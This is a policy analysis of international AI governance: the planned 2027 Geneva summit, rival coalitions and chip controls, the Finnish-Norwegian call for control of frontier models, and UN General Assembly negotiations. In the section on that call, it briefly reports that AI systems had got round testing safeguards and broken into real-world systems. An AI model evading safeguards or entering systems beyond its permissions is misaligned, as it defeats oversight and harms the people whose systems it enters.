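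The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) assumed that the summit would add nothing to federal spending, because existing budgets, partners and sponsors would cover it. By August 2026 the government put the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million, which Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) called rather modest beside earlier summits. The estimate is for the main event, so a government using it as a guide should budget separately for policing and side events.

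Sponsors create a trust problem because the companies most likely to pay are often those whose products the ministers will discuss. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), financial contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. That is the right rule, but outsiders can't tell from a promise alone whether it is being followed. A host could make the promise more credible by publishing what each sponsor gives and keeping sponsors away from the drafts.

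The rule also doesn't address the host's own interest in pleasing companies. Rösti told a business forum in September 2026 that the summit's most important goal was to present Switzerland as the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). A country competing for AI investment has a reason to avoid proposals that AI companies dislike, even if none of them sponsors the summit.

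The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the European particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to coordinate the preparations. As the Federal Council's delegate, she will help set the summit's direction, bring in senior guests and encourage initiatives that could lead to results. Many governments jointly fund and oversee CERN, so she has experience of working with states that want different things. But she is not a minister, so she will need the government's backing for any proposal that would commit Switzerland to something.

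### Date and level of attendance

Switzerland scheduled its summit back to back with AI for Good, an annual conference in Geneva on practical uses of AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, organises the conference. NDTV (2026) reported that the summit will be at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre. A small delegation can attend both meetings in one trip, and many countries already have diplomats in Geneva. But a conference on AI's uses in health or farming may draw attention away from the summit's discussion of AI's risks.

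The gap between summits has grown each time, from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen before Geneva. A longer gap gives officials time to agree a text and spares governments constant travel, but a declaration can be out of date before anyone reviews it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, argued in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that AI systems now become more powerful in weeks and months, so Geneva has to produce results without waiting for a later summit. If summits can't be held more often, the host can at least arrange for officials to review the commitments between them.

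Switzerland has decided to invite mainly ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government. Rösti described this as a way to have "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). Ministers can spend an afternoon on how to evaluate a model, whereas leaders tend to give speeches and need far more security. But leaders can settle disputes between their own ministries, and they attract the publicity that makes a broken promise embarrassing. The Seoul summit included both, with leaders on video and ministers in person, which limited the demands on leaders' time.

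### Scope and invitations

The Geneva summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. These priorities give almost any government a reason to come, but they don't specify what governments will have to decide. A narrower scope, such as how to test models that could assist a cyberattack, would attract fewer countries but give officials a clearer task.

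Rösti wants few rules from the summit. In July 2026 he said that the UN should present a minimal form of governance, and he favoured an industry system for certifying companies with good practices, according to Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Many governments would share his worry that heavy rules could drive companies away. But if the host leaves rules to the UN and standards to industry, the summit has less to negotiate.

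A summit host also risks repeating other people's work. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider listed several existing forums, including UN meetings and the OECD, and said that Switzerland would try to bring them together and build on the earlier summits. He also wanted to help communities with few resources find their way around these forums. That would be useful, since a ministry with three officials can't follow a dozen meetings, but it is a separate task from getting the United States and China to accept limits.

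A summit's scope and its invitations affect each other, since a host that wants to discuss military AI would have to invite defence ministries as well as ministers for AI. Representatives of previous host countries will also be in Geneva and can explain what earlier signatories meant by a phrase and which compromises failed.

### Preparing the text

Delegations settle most of a summit text before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to EU member states on 10 February 2026, is almost word for word what countries endorsed in New Delhi nine days later, though the number of countries was still blank. Before the Paris summit, EU governments used a written procedure, in which capitals approve a document without meeting. They finished on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council's *End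 of written procedure* (2025).

A summit's deadline therefore puts pressure mainly on officials in the weeks before it. A host that rewrites the text on the last night risks losing governments that need approval from a cabinet or partners. Rösti seems to have this risk in mind for Geneva. He said Switzerland did not want to negotiate anything unfinished and was aiming for a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later.

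More guests also make a demanding text harder to agree. Suppose each government independently has a 97 per cent chance of accepting a demanding clause. With 28 governments, as at Bletchley, the chance that all accept it is 0.97²⁸, or about 43 per cent. With the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi text, it falls to about 6 per cent. Real governments watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a summit can still issue a declaration if a few refuse to sign. But a host that insists on every signature will usually have to remove the clause.

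A host must then choose between strong wording and a long list of signatories. The choice is easier if the host finds out early whose refusal would matter. For a text on testing frontier models, a refusal by the United States would matter much more than one by a country without frontier model companies, because the US government has the most influence over the companies concerned. Dropping every demand does not guarantee unanimity, since even the mild Paris text lost a major power.

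### The next host

The series may end if a host has no successor. Bletchley and New Delhi each closed with the next two hosts in place, which protects the series if one of them withdraws. Consecutive hosts have also worked together. Britain co-hosted in Seoul, India co-hosted in Paris, and Parmelin named the UAE as a partner for Geneva, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. An incoming host that helps to prepare a summit learns which governments objected to what, and it can take over contacts that would otherwise be lost when the outgoing team leaves.

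Cooperation between hosts does not oblige the next one to continue the same work, as the Seoul ministers' thresholds showed. South Korea set a deadline that fell at the French summit, but France controlled the agenda at that point. Rösti's plan to develop the Geneva declaration a year later has the same weakness, because the UAE will be in charge by then. Switzerland could reduce the risk by asking the UAE, before the Geneva summit ends, to announce a session at which governments and companies report what they have done. It could also give the work to a body that will continue after the summit.

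### Did the wider agenda push safety aside?

Critics say that successive hosts added subjects until safety became marginal. After Paris, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Members of all the groups in Switzerland's National Council, the lower house of parliament, made a similar complaint. They wanted the Geneva summit to centre on extreme risks and seek verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

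The texts largely support the critics. At Bletchley, governments wrote about catastrophic harm, and in Seoul their ministers gave examples of capabilities that might cross a threshold. In Paris, safety was one concern among several. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration, and secure and trusted AI, one of its seven themes, gets two short paragraphs. No later summit's main text repeated the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back a model if they could not control its risks.

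Defenders of the wider agenda reply that it kept more states involved. Many governments have no frontier AI company and want affordable computing, training and access to models. A summit devoted to dangers they can't control offers them little. The lists of signatories support this argument. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and twelve endorsed New Delhi's, while the number from Latin America and the Caribbean rose from two to thirteen. But India also invited far more countries than Britain did, so some of the increase is due to the longer guest list rather than the agenda.

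China fits the defence less well. It endorsed the Bletchley text, which was the most concerned with safety, although Britain had offered it no broad programme on development. It did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, which was more specific about thresholds, but it joined the statements from Paris and New Delhi. This suggests that China may object less to safety as a subject than to detailed commitments drafted mainly by American allies, though four summits are too few to be sure.

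American policy also complicates the argument. Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration was hostile to regulation. The United States might have refused to sign France's text even if it had covered only safety, and might still have signed India's if the agenda had been shorter and the wording just as vague. The history doesn't show that hosts could have kept the strong language of 2023 by not adding subjects.

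Still, a host can pursue the two aims in separate documents. Britain had a general declaration for everyone and a statement on testing for a smaller group, and Seoul had a separate text for companies. A host could use the broad declaration to keep developing countries involved and negotiate a shorter text with the governments and companies able to carry it out. States outside the smaller group might see the broad text as a consolation prize, so the host would need to offer them something useful, such as help testing models in their own languages.

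Swiss politicians are now arguing over how much of this to attempt. One parliamentary motion asked the government to use Geneva to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from highly capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the government opposed the motion but shared some of its concerns. On 19 November 2026, however, the government said it was ready to accept a cross-party proposal to seek internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reported that the government gave no reasons and that the National Council would vote next. If the proposal passes, Switzerland will have at most about seven months to turn a summit built around two broad priorities into one that can also negotiate standards.

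## Choosing who takes part: allies, rivals or a coalition of smaller states

If Switzerland negotiates minimum standards for the most capable models, it will have to decide whose agreement it needs. A group of allies could discuss tests in detail and share the results. A group that includes both China and the United States could reach nearly all the companies that build frontier AI, but would probably ask much less of them. Finland and Norway tried a different approach in September 2026, launching a coalition without China or the United States.

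### How the danger affects the guest list

A small group of partners has fewer objections to overcome. Its members often exchange intelligence already, so they can show one another test results they would hide from a rival. They can also start early and admit others later. However, latecomers may resent rules they had no part in writing, and a state left outside may set up a competing body. A wide group avoids that resentment but usually agrees on a vaguer text, as in New Delhi.

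Whom to invite depends partly on the danger the talks address. Strict rules for some companies can prevent more accidents than mild rules for all. Suppose ten companies build frontier models and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, for an expected total of 0.2 accidents a year. If allies adopt a testing rule that halves the risk at six of the companies, the total falls by 30 per cent, to 0.14. A mild rule for all ten would have to cut each company's risk by more than 30 per cent to do better.

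Rules against misuse, by contrast, need every state with a leading developer to take part, because attackers look for the model with the weakest protection. Safeguards at nine companies still help if the tenth company's unguarded model is much less capable, but the best American and Chinese models are close in performance.

Mistaken escalation is a risk between particular pairs of armed forces, and no agreement among allies can stop a Chinese and an American commander from misreading each other. A host with several dangers on its agenda may need several guest lists. Britain did roughly this at Bletchley when it included China on the first day only.

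### Three arrangements among like-minded states

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it held the G7 presidency. The other G7 members are the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU also takes part. That October the G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A company that follows the code looks for risks before and after it releases a model, publishes the model's limitations and shares information about incidents.

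In February 2025 the OECD added a questionnaire in which developers describe how they apply the code. About twenty organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered in the first round. Outsiders can use the answers to compare companies, but the companies write them and nobody audits them. In 2024 Japan had formed a Friends Group, initially of about 50 countries and regions. Governments outside the G7 bring their own concerns to the process. In the Norwegian Government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, for example, a speaker for Norway dwelt on AI-enabled fraud and said that the country could not tackle it alone.

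The Council of Europe's convention on AI is legally binding but has moved more slowly. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. It obliges parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, each party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies by other means. That choice made it easier for governments with different legal systems to take part, but it weakened the treaty's coverage of frontier AI, since private companies build most frontier models.

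The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. In October 2026 the convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force. Even then, a state that did not help draft it, such as China, could join only by invitation and with the consent of every party.

The third arrangement links government bodies that test AI models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. Their specialists have tested the same models side by side, in several languages and later on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They wanted to learn why two competent teams can get different results from one model. Governments need to know this before they can rely on one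 another's tests. The work does not commit any member to a policy.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names that year. The change suited a US administration that disliked talk of AI safety, and the new name describes the network's joint testing fairly accurately. The network still does not include China. Chinese institutions formed an AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 to deal with foreign institutes, but the association has no seat.

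If China stays out and its testers develop their own methods, neither side will have much reason to trust the other's results. But the members have reason to be cautious about including China, because a detailed test of a dangerous ability can show a rival how to bring that ability out. They could start by sharing methods for testing harmless tasks, which would reveal little.

Some countries also work on testing in pairs. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers agreed to explore closer work between Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, on testing and the risks of advanced systems. Two governments can arrange this kind of cooperation in months, and a wider group can adopt whatever works.

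### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and published a 13-point action plan for global AI governance. The plan covers computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries, with the UN as the main channel for governance. Safety is one item among many, so the plan has more in common with the New Delhi summit than with Bletchley.

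A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the organisation, which will be based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian states. Under the agreement, members will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary mentions no power to test models, inspect companies or penalise members.

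The signed agreement gives the organisation founding members, a headquarters and a purpose. A government considering joining would also want to know how members will vote, who will pay and whether Chinese companies will have to follow any standards that emerge. If so, the organisation could reach developers that the Hiroshima code and the institute network do not. Otherwise, it may mostly offer training, technology and a place in Chinese-led discussions, which could still appeal to a country with no frontier AI company.

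Other governments have divided over the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its founders include large countries, such as Brazil and Indonesia, that are not simply Chinese allies. The United States stayed out. In its 2025 AI action plan, published in the same week as China's, it had promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. His presence gave the organisation some standing, though the UN had launched its own forum only days before. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the UN forum's meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, as the first on AI to seat all 193 member states together.

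### Pax Silica and the chip rule

The United States has organised its partners around supply chains. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure everything from minerals to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined it in signing the first declaration, which is non-binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. The State Department said the group was "not about isolating others". But LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025) reported that the members also promised to protect sensitive technology from access or control by "countries of concern". That phrase seems to refer to China.

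Ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. India, Qatar and the UAE joined the seven that had signed in December. The signatories declared economic security fundamental to national security and reaffirmed their cooperation in enforcing rules that keep sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. If that group takes up frontier model security, its members could arrive at a summit with an agreed position.

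The next day the US Commerce Department issued a rule that affected one of the signatories. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for an American-owned company that meets reporting requirements. The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

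Reports differed on when the rule would start. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gave 19 November, while The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* gave 90 days after publication. This may be because, according to The Vanguard USA, the rule takes effect on publication but data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

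The US chip export rule mainly burdens Singapore's own companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* reported that Singtel, the national telecoms group, will need licences that an American operator in the same building could avoid. The government said it was studying the rule carefully and discussing "trusted access" with Washington, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks. But HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* noted that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

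Pax Silica membership did not keep Singapore off the Commerce Department's list. The department said it chose the five countries because chips sent there were more likely than usual to be diverted. The list includes countries from both blocs, since Brazil and Indonesia are founders of the Shanghai organisation.

### Can a member of one bloc host the other?

Most hosts of AI talks have some tie to Pax Silica. The table is based on the signatories above and the first participants listed in ETV Bharat's *US Announces New 'Pax Silica' Initiative With 8 Nations* (2025).

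| State | Part in AI talks | Pax Silica launch, December 2025 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI summit, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | AI summit and military AI summit, 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| France | AI summit, 2025 | Outside, though the EU attended | Did not sign |
| India | AI summit, 2026 | Outside | Signed |
| Switzerland | AI summit, 2027 | Outside | Did not sign |
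| UAE | AI summit, 2028 | Took part | Signed |
| Netherlands | Military AI summit, 2023 | Took part | Did not sign |
| Spain | Military AI summit, 2026 | Outside, though the EU attended | Did not sign |
| Singapore | Unofficial expert talks | Signed | Signed |

China has often accepted American partners as venues. During the trade dispute of 2025, Chinese and American negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. Britain, Sweden and Spain belong to NATO, and South Korea is an American treaty ally, which are closer ties than a declaration on supply chains. Trump went to Shenzhen in November 2026, so a host's membership of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation can't by itself rule it out for Washington.

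Hosting an AI summit takes more trust than providing a venue, because the host controls the invitations and drafts. Beijing would want to know whether Chinese companies under American sanctions could attend, and whether Washington had seen the draft first. The UAE's 2028 summit will test that trust better than the trade talks did. The UAE could reassure China by publishing its rules for inviting companies and by keeping the officials who handle Pax Silica away from the summit text. It could also share the chair with a government outside Pax Silica.

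Brokering an agreement on chips would be even harder for a signatory like Singapore. It needs American licences for its own data centres, so it has a reason to avoid any proposal that might annoy Washington. A mediator's known sympathy for one side can make some of its messages easier to believe, but China would have little reason to trust Singapore's judgement of what counts as fair access to chips. Singapore's dependence on American licences would matter much less in talks about a telephone line for AI incidents.

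### The call by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, during the annual gathering of leaders at the UN in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The coalition came together quickly. Støre said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied to his message within ten minutes to say that Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

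The text appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
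- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in all regions access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Press accounts disagree on how many countries signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives a total of 21 countries and the Commission by the next day. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub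 control uman”* reports 22 states, probably because it counted each leader as a country.

The founding group was more varied than the G7. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, along with Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the UAE. Kazakhstan also signed, two months after joining China's organisation. A government can evidently support both, since neither text requires exclusive loyalty.

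The leaders left the proposed institution vague. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a similar agency within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. DCNews took this as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN. Whether inspectors could examine AI models as they examine nuclear plants is a separate technical problem.

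The call creates no duties, agency or thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. It also doesn't ask anyone to pause development. This makes it easier to sign, but leaves open the hardest question, which is who would define the threshold, measure the model and decide what happens next if states are to meet when a model crosses one.

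Guterres welcomed the initiative, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but the United States and China, which have the most frontier developers, did not sign. Stubb argued that guardrails would serve both countries, but Trump told the General Assembly that week that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI through new structures of global governance. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea and India were also absent at the launch, so the coalition lacked several middle powers with strong AI companies or chip industries.

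Støre and Stubb have kept the initiative going. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, and experts from interested states will study how to make AI safer and what international mechanisms might help, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. In a parallel effort, French President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November a joint text with governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

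The two texts overlap heavily, and Finland supports both. Companies have signed the French text, while the Finnish-Norwegian one has more of a plan for governments, so the sponsors would gain by merging the technical work.

### Do middle powers have leverage?

Middle powers influence companies most directly through access to their markets. The EU's AI Act already requires developers who sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and report serious incidents. António Costa, the president of the European Council, argued after a leaders' meeting in Dublin on 13 November that experience with the law could help the EU shape international standards. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global treaty would take years, while the EU and the United States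 could enforce existing laws against developers now.

The coalition's size matters because a company will leave a market if staying costs more than it earns there. Suppose a required test, including the delay it causes, costs a developer 5 per cent of its yearly profit. A country that supplies 2 per cent of that profit can't insist on the test. Five such countries, which together supply 10 per cent, can insist on it if they accept one common test and all threaten to close their markets. If Washington persuades three of them to drop out, the other two supply only 4 per cent, which is too little. The coalition also has to convince the company that it would cut off its own businesses and hospitals from a model they use every day.

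That threat is weaker when buyers have no good substitute. The background paper for the Dublin meeting listed computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software as areas where Europe depends on outside suppliers, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). A European government that blocked an American model might hurt its own economy more than it hurt the developer, at least until Mistral or another European company could offer a replacement.

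Chip equipment looks like a stronger source of leverage, though it would be hard to use against the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and German companies supply other parts of the process that are hard to replace. So far, the Netherlands has used its position mainly to support American policy, by restricting ASML's sales to China. Using such restrictions against the United States would be much riskier, because the United States protects the Netherlands through NATO and supplies components for the machines. Even a complete halt in sales would slow future chip production but leave existing AI models running.

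Countries with large data centres have influence because computing power is scarce. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Host governments could in principle demand safety tests from the developers who rent their data centres. But this influence is fragile, because the new American rule shows that Washington can claim authority over the chips wherever they are. A host country would lose its bargaining power if it lost its licences.

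Smaller states can also give or withhold legitimacy. China wanted founding members for its organisation, and the United States wanted signatures on its supply-chain pact. A country that both sides are courting can ask for something in return, such as access to testing skills or a promise to report incidents. AI companies want endorsement too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN in September that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions about AI alone. The companies' wish for endorsement gives middle powers a way to work with them even when the US government objects to global rules.

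Sceptics reply that legitimacy rarely changes what a great power does when it believes it is in a race. Many analysts quoted in the Wall Street Journal's account thought a global standards body would achieve little without Washington and Beijing. The countries that pressed hardest for controls were mostly consumers of AI, and they hold different assets. The Netherlands has chip equipment, the UAE has data centres and the EU has a market, so each would be asking the others to take risks it would not face itself.

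On this evidence, middle powers have a fair chance of getting companies to accept independent tests and report incidents, because these states control markets and the companies say they want common rules. They have much less chance of setting the pace of AI development in the United States or China, and almost none of limiting either country's armed forces. The Finnish-Norwegian coalition could therefore begin with its request to companies and agree on one test that all members would recognise, without waiting for a new institution.

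An institution with any influence over the great powers will need a forum to which they already belong. Støre told Politico that he would like the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. China and the United States both belong to the G20. Britain did not sign the call at its launch, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a leading topic of the G20's discussions in 2027.

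## Taking AI to the UN General Assembly

The G20 brings the United States and China together but leaves out most of the world's governments. The General Assembly includes every UN member state and gives each one an equal vote. Its resolutions on AI are only recommendations, but it can create UN bodies and appoint people to them. It has used that power to set up a scientific panel and an annual conference on civilian AI.

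### How a resolution moves through the Assembly

A resolution usually starts with one state, the sponsor, whose diplomats write a first version called the zero draft. They try it out on friendly delegations, then invite all members to informal consultations, where delegates go through the text paragraph by paragraph. The sponsor decides which changes to accept. Meanwhile it looks for co-sponsors, states that add their names to the draft. If many sign on, states with doubts can see that few others would join them in opposing it.

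If the Assembly has already decided it needs a text, its president usually appoints two facilitators to lead the consultations and write the drafts. One normally comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They do much the same work as the chair of a treaty conference.

When the talks seem finished, the sponsor or facilitators can check for agreement with a *silence procedure*. They send out a final draft with a deadline and treat silence as consent. If a delegation objects in time, it "breaks silence" and the talks reopen. Each government therefore has to decide whether its remaining complaint is worth delaying everyone else. A short deadline favours large missions, because small ones may not hear back from their capitals in time.

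The text then goes to the full Assembly. If nobody asks for a vote, the president declares it adopted by consensus. A state that dislikes the text can let it pass and read out its objections afterwards. Any member can instead request a recorded vote, which shows how each state voted. Abstentions don't count, so most resolutions pass if more states vote yes than no.

An objector can therefore prevent unanimity but cannot block the resolution on its own. A sponsor will make some concessions to win unanimous support, especially when the objector is a great power, but it can refuse a demand that would remove the resolution's substance.

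### Two rivals back each other's texts

The United States sponsored the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution encouraged "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would help development, and called on states to stop using AI systems that they could not operate in line with human rights law.

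China followed with a resolution on capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, equipment or institutions to use and govern AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 sponsors and American support. The resolution urged richer countries to share knowledge and help with infrastructure, and called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. China could cite that phrase to criticize American chip controls, but the text did not name them, which made it easier for the United States to accept.

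Both sponsors left out military AI, which the Assembly addresses in separate resolutions. Neither called for binding limits on frontier models or a body to inspect them. The American text did not require companies to share their technology, and the Chinese text contained much less on testing and human rights.

Each government could therefore support its rival without giving up much. Opposing help for poorer countries would have damaged Washington's relations with states whose votes it wanted on other subjects, and China's support for the US resolution in March gave Washington another reason to support China's in July. The two resolutions show that rivals can agree on wording when each leads on its preferred subject, but they are poor evidence that either would accept a limit on its own companies.

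### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at a UN summit in New York on 22 September 2024. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment, but a large majority voted not to consider it, and the pact then passed without a vote. In an annex, the Global Digital Compact, the leaders decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres had set up.

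The compact left states to decide later how many experts would sit on the panel, who would choose them, and whether the Dialogue would produce anything beyond speeches. In November 2024 the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, appointed the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to find agreement. They held the first consultation on 17 January 2025, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

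### How Costa Rica and Spain reached a text

After consulting states twice and outside groups once, the two ambassadors sent out a paper in late February covering only the points of broad convergence, according to their covering letter (United Nations (2025)). This gave delegations a starting point before they reached the harder questions.

The zero draft followed on 19 March. It proposed a committee of 20 experts and a second body of 40 members, according to Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The facilitators revised the draft four times over the next four months. They added compromises, but CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reported that the second revision, in June, contained less detail on both the panel and the Dialogue. Leaving out disputed details is often the quickest way to reach agreement,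 but they still have to be settled later.

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, which meant it would be treated as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one probably did, because a fifth revision, dated 1 August, accompanied the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) of 19 August. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August.

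The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) contains the July draft. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is the final resolution. Comparing the resolution with the July draft and earlier drafts shows where states made concessions.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted resolution |
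|---|---|---|
| Structure of the panel | March: 20 experts and a second body of 40 | One panel of 40 |
| Governments' part in choosing members | July: no special weight for their nominees | "Due consideration" for their nominees |
| Limit on members | July: two from the same employer or institution | Two from the same employer, institution or country |
| Result of the second Dialogue | July: a negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
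| Military AI | Late June: outside the resolution's subject | Outside the work of the panel and the Dialogue too |

Negotiators argued longest over the panel's independence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel that might let governments influence the science. The final wording on nominations gave developing countries part of what they wanted, but panel members still serve in a personal capacity.

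Governments agreed more easily on limiting the influence of technology companies and the UN. Oweke says that UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby states to expand their own mandates. States refused to let the UN's digital office run the panel's secretariat alone and called on a group of agencies instead. They also told Guterres to support the panel and the Dialogue within existing resources, so any additional support depends on voluntary donations, which the UN must make public.

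The last weeks of negotiations weakened the Dialogue more than the panel. The June draft provided for a separate resolution on AI governance, with new facilitators to steer the talks, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, but by August only consultations remained. That change eased the concerns of states that feared the UN would start writing rules, while still leaving a forum where other states could ask for them.

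### Choosing the panel

Guterres published an open call for candidates, who had to disclose any financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed about 2,600 candidates, according to an Associated Press report carried by Inquirer. Guterres then had to recommend 40 people, balanced by region, sex and field of knowledge, for the Assembly to appoint.

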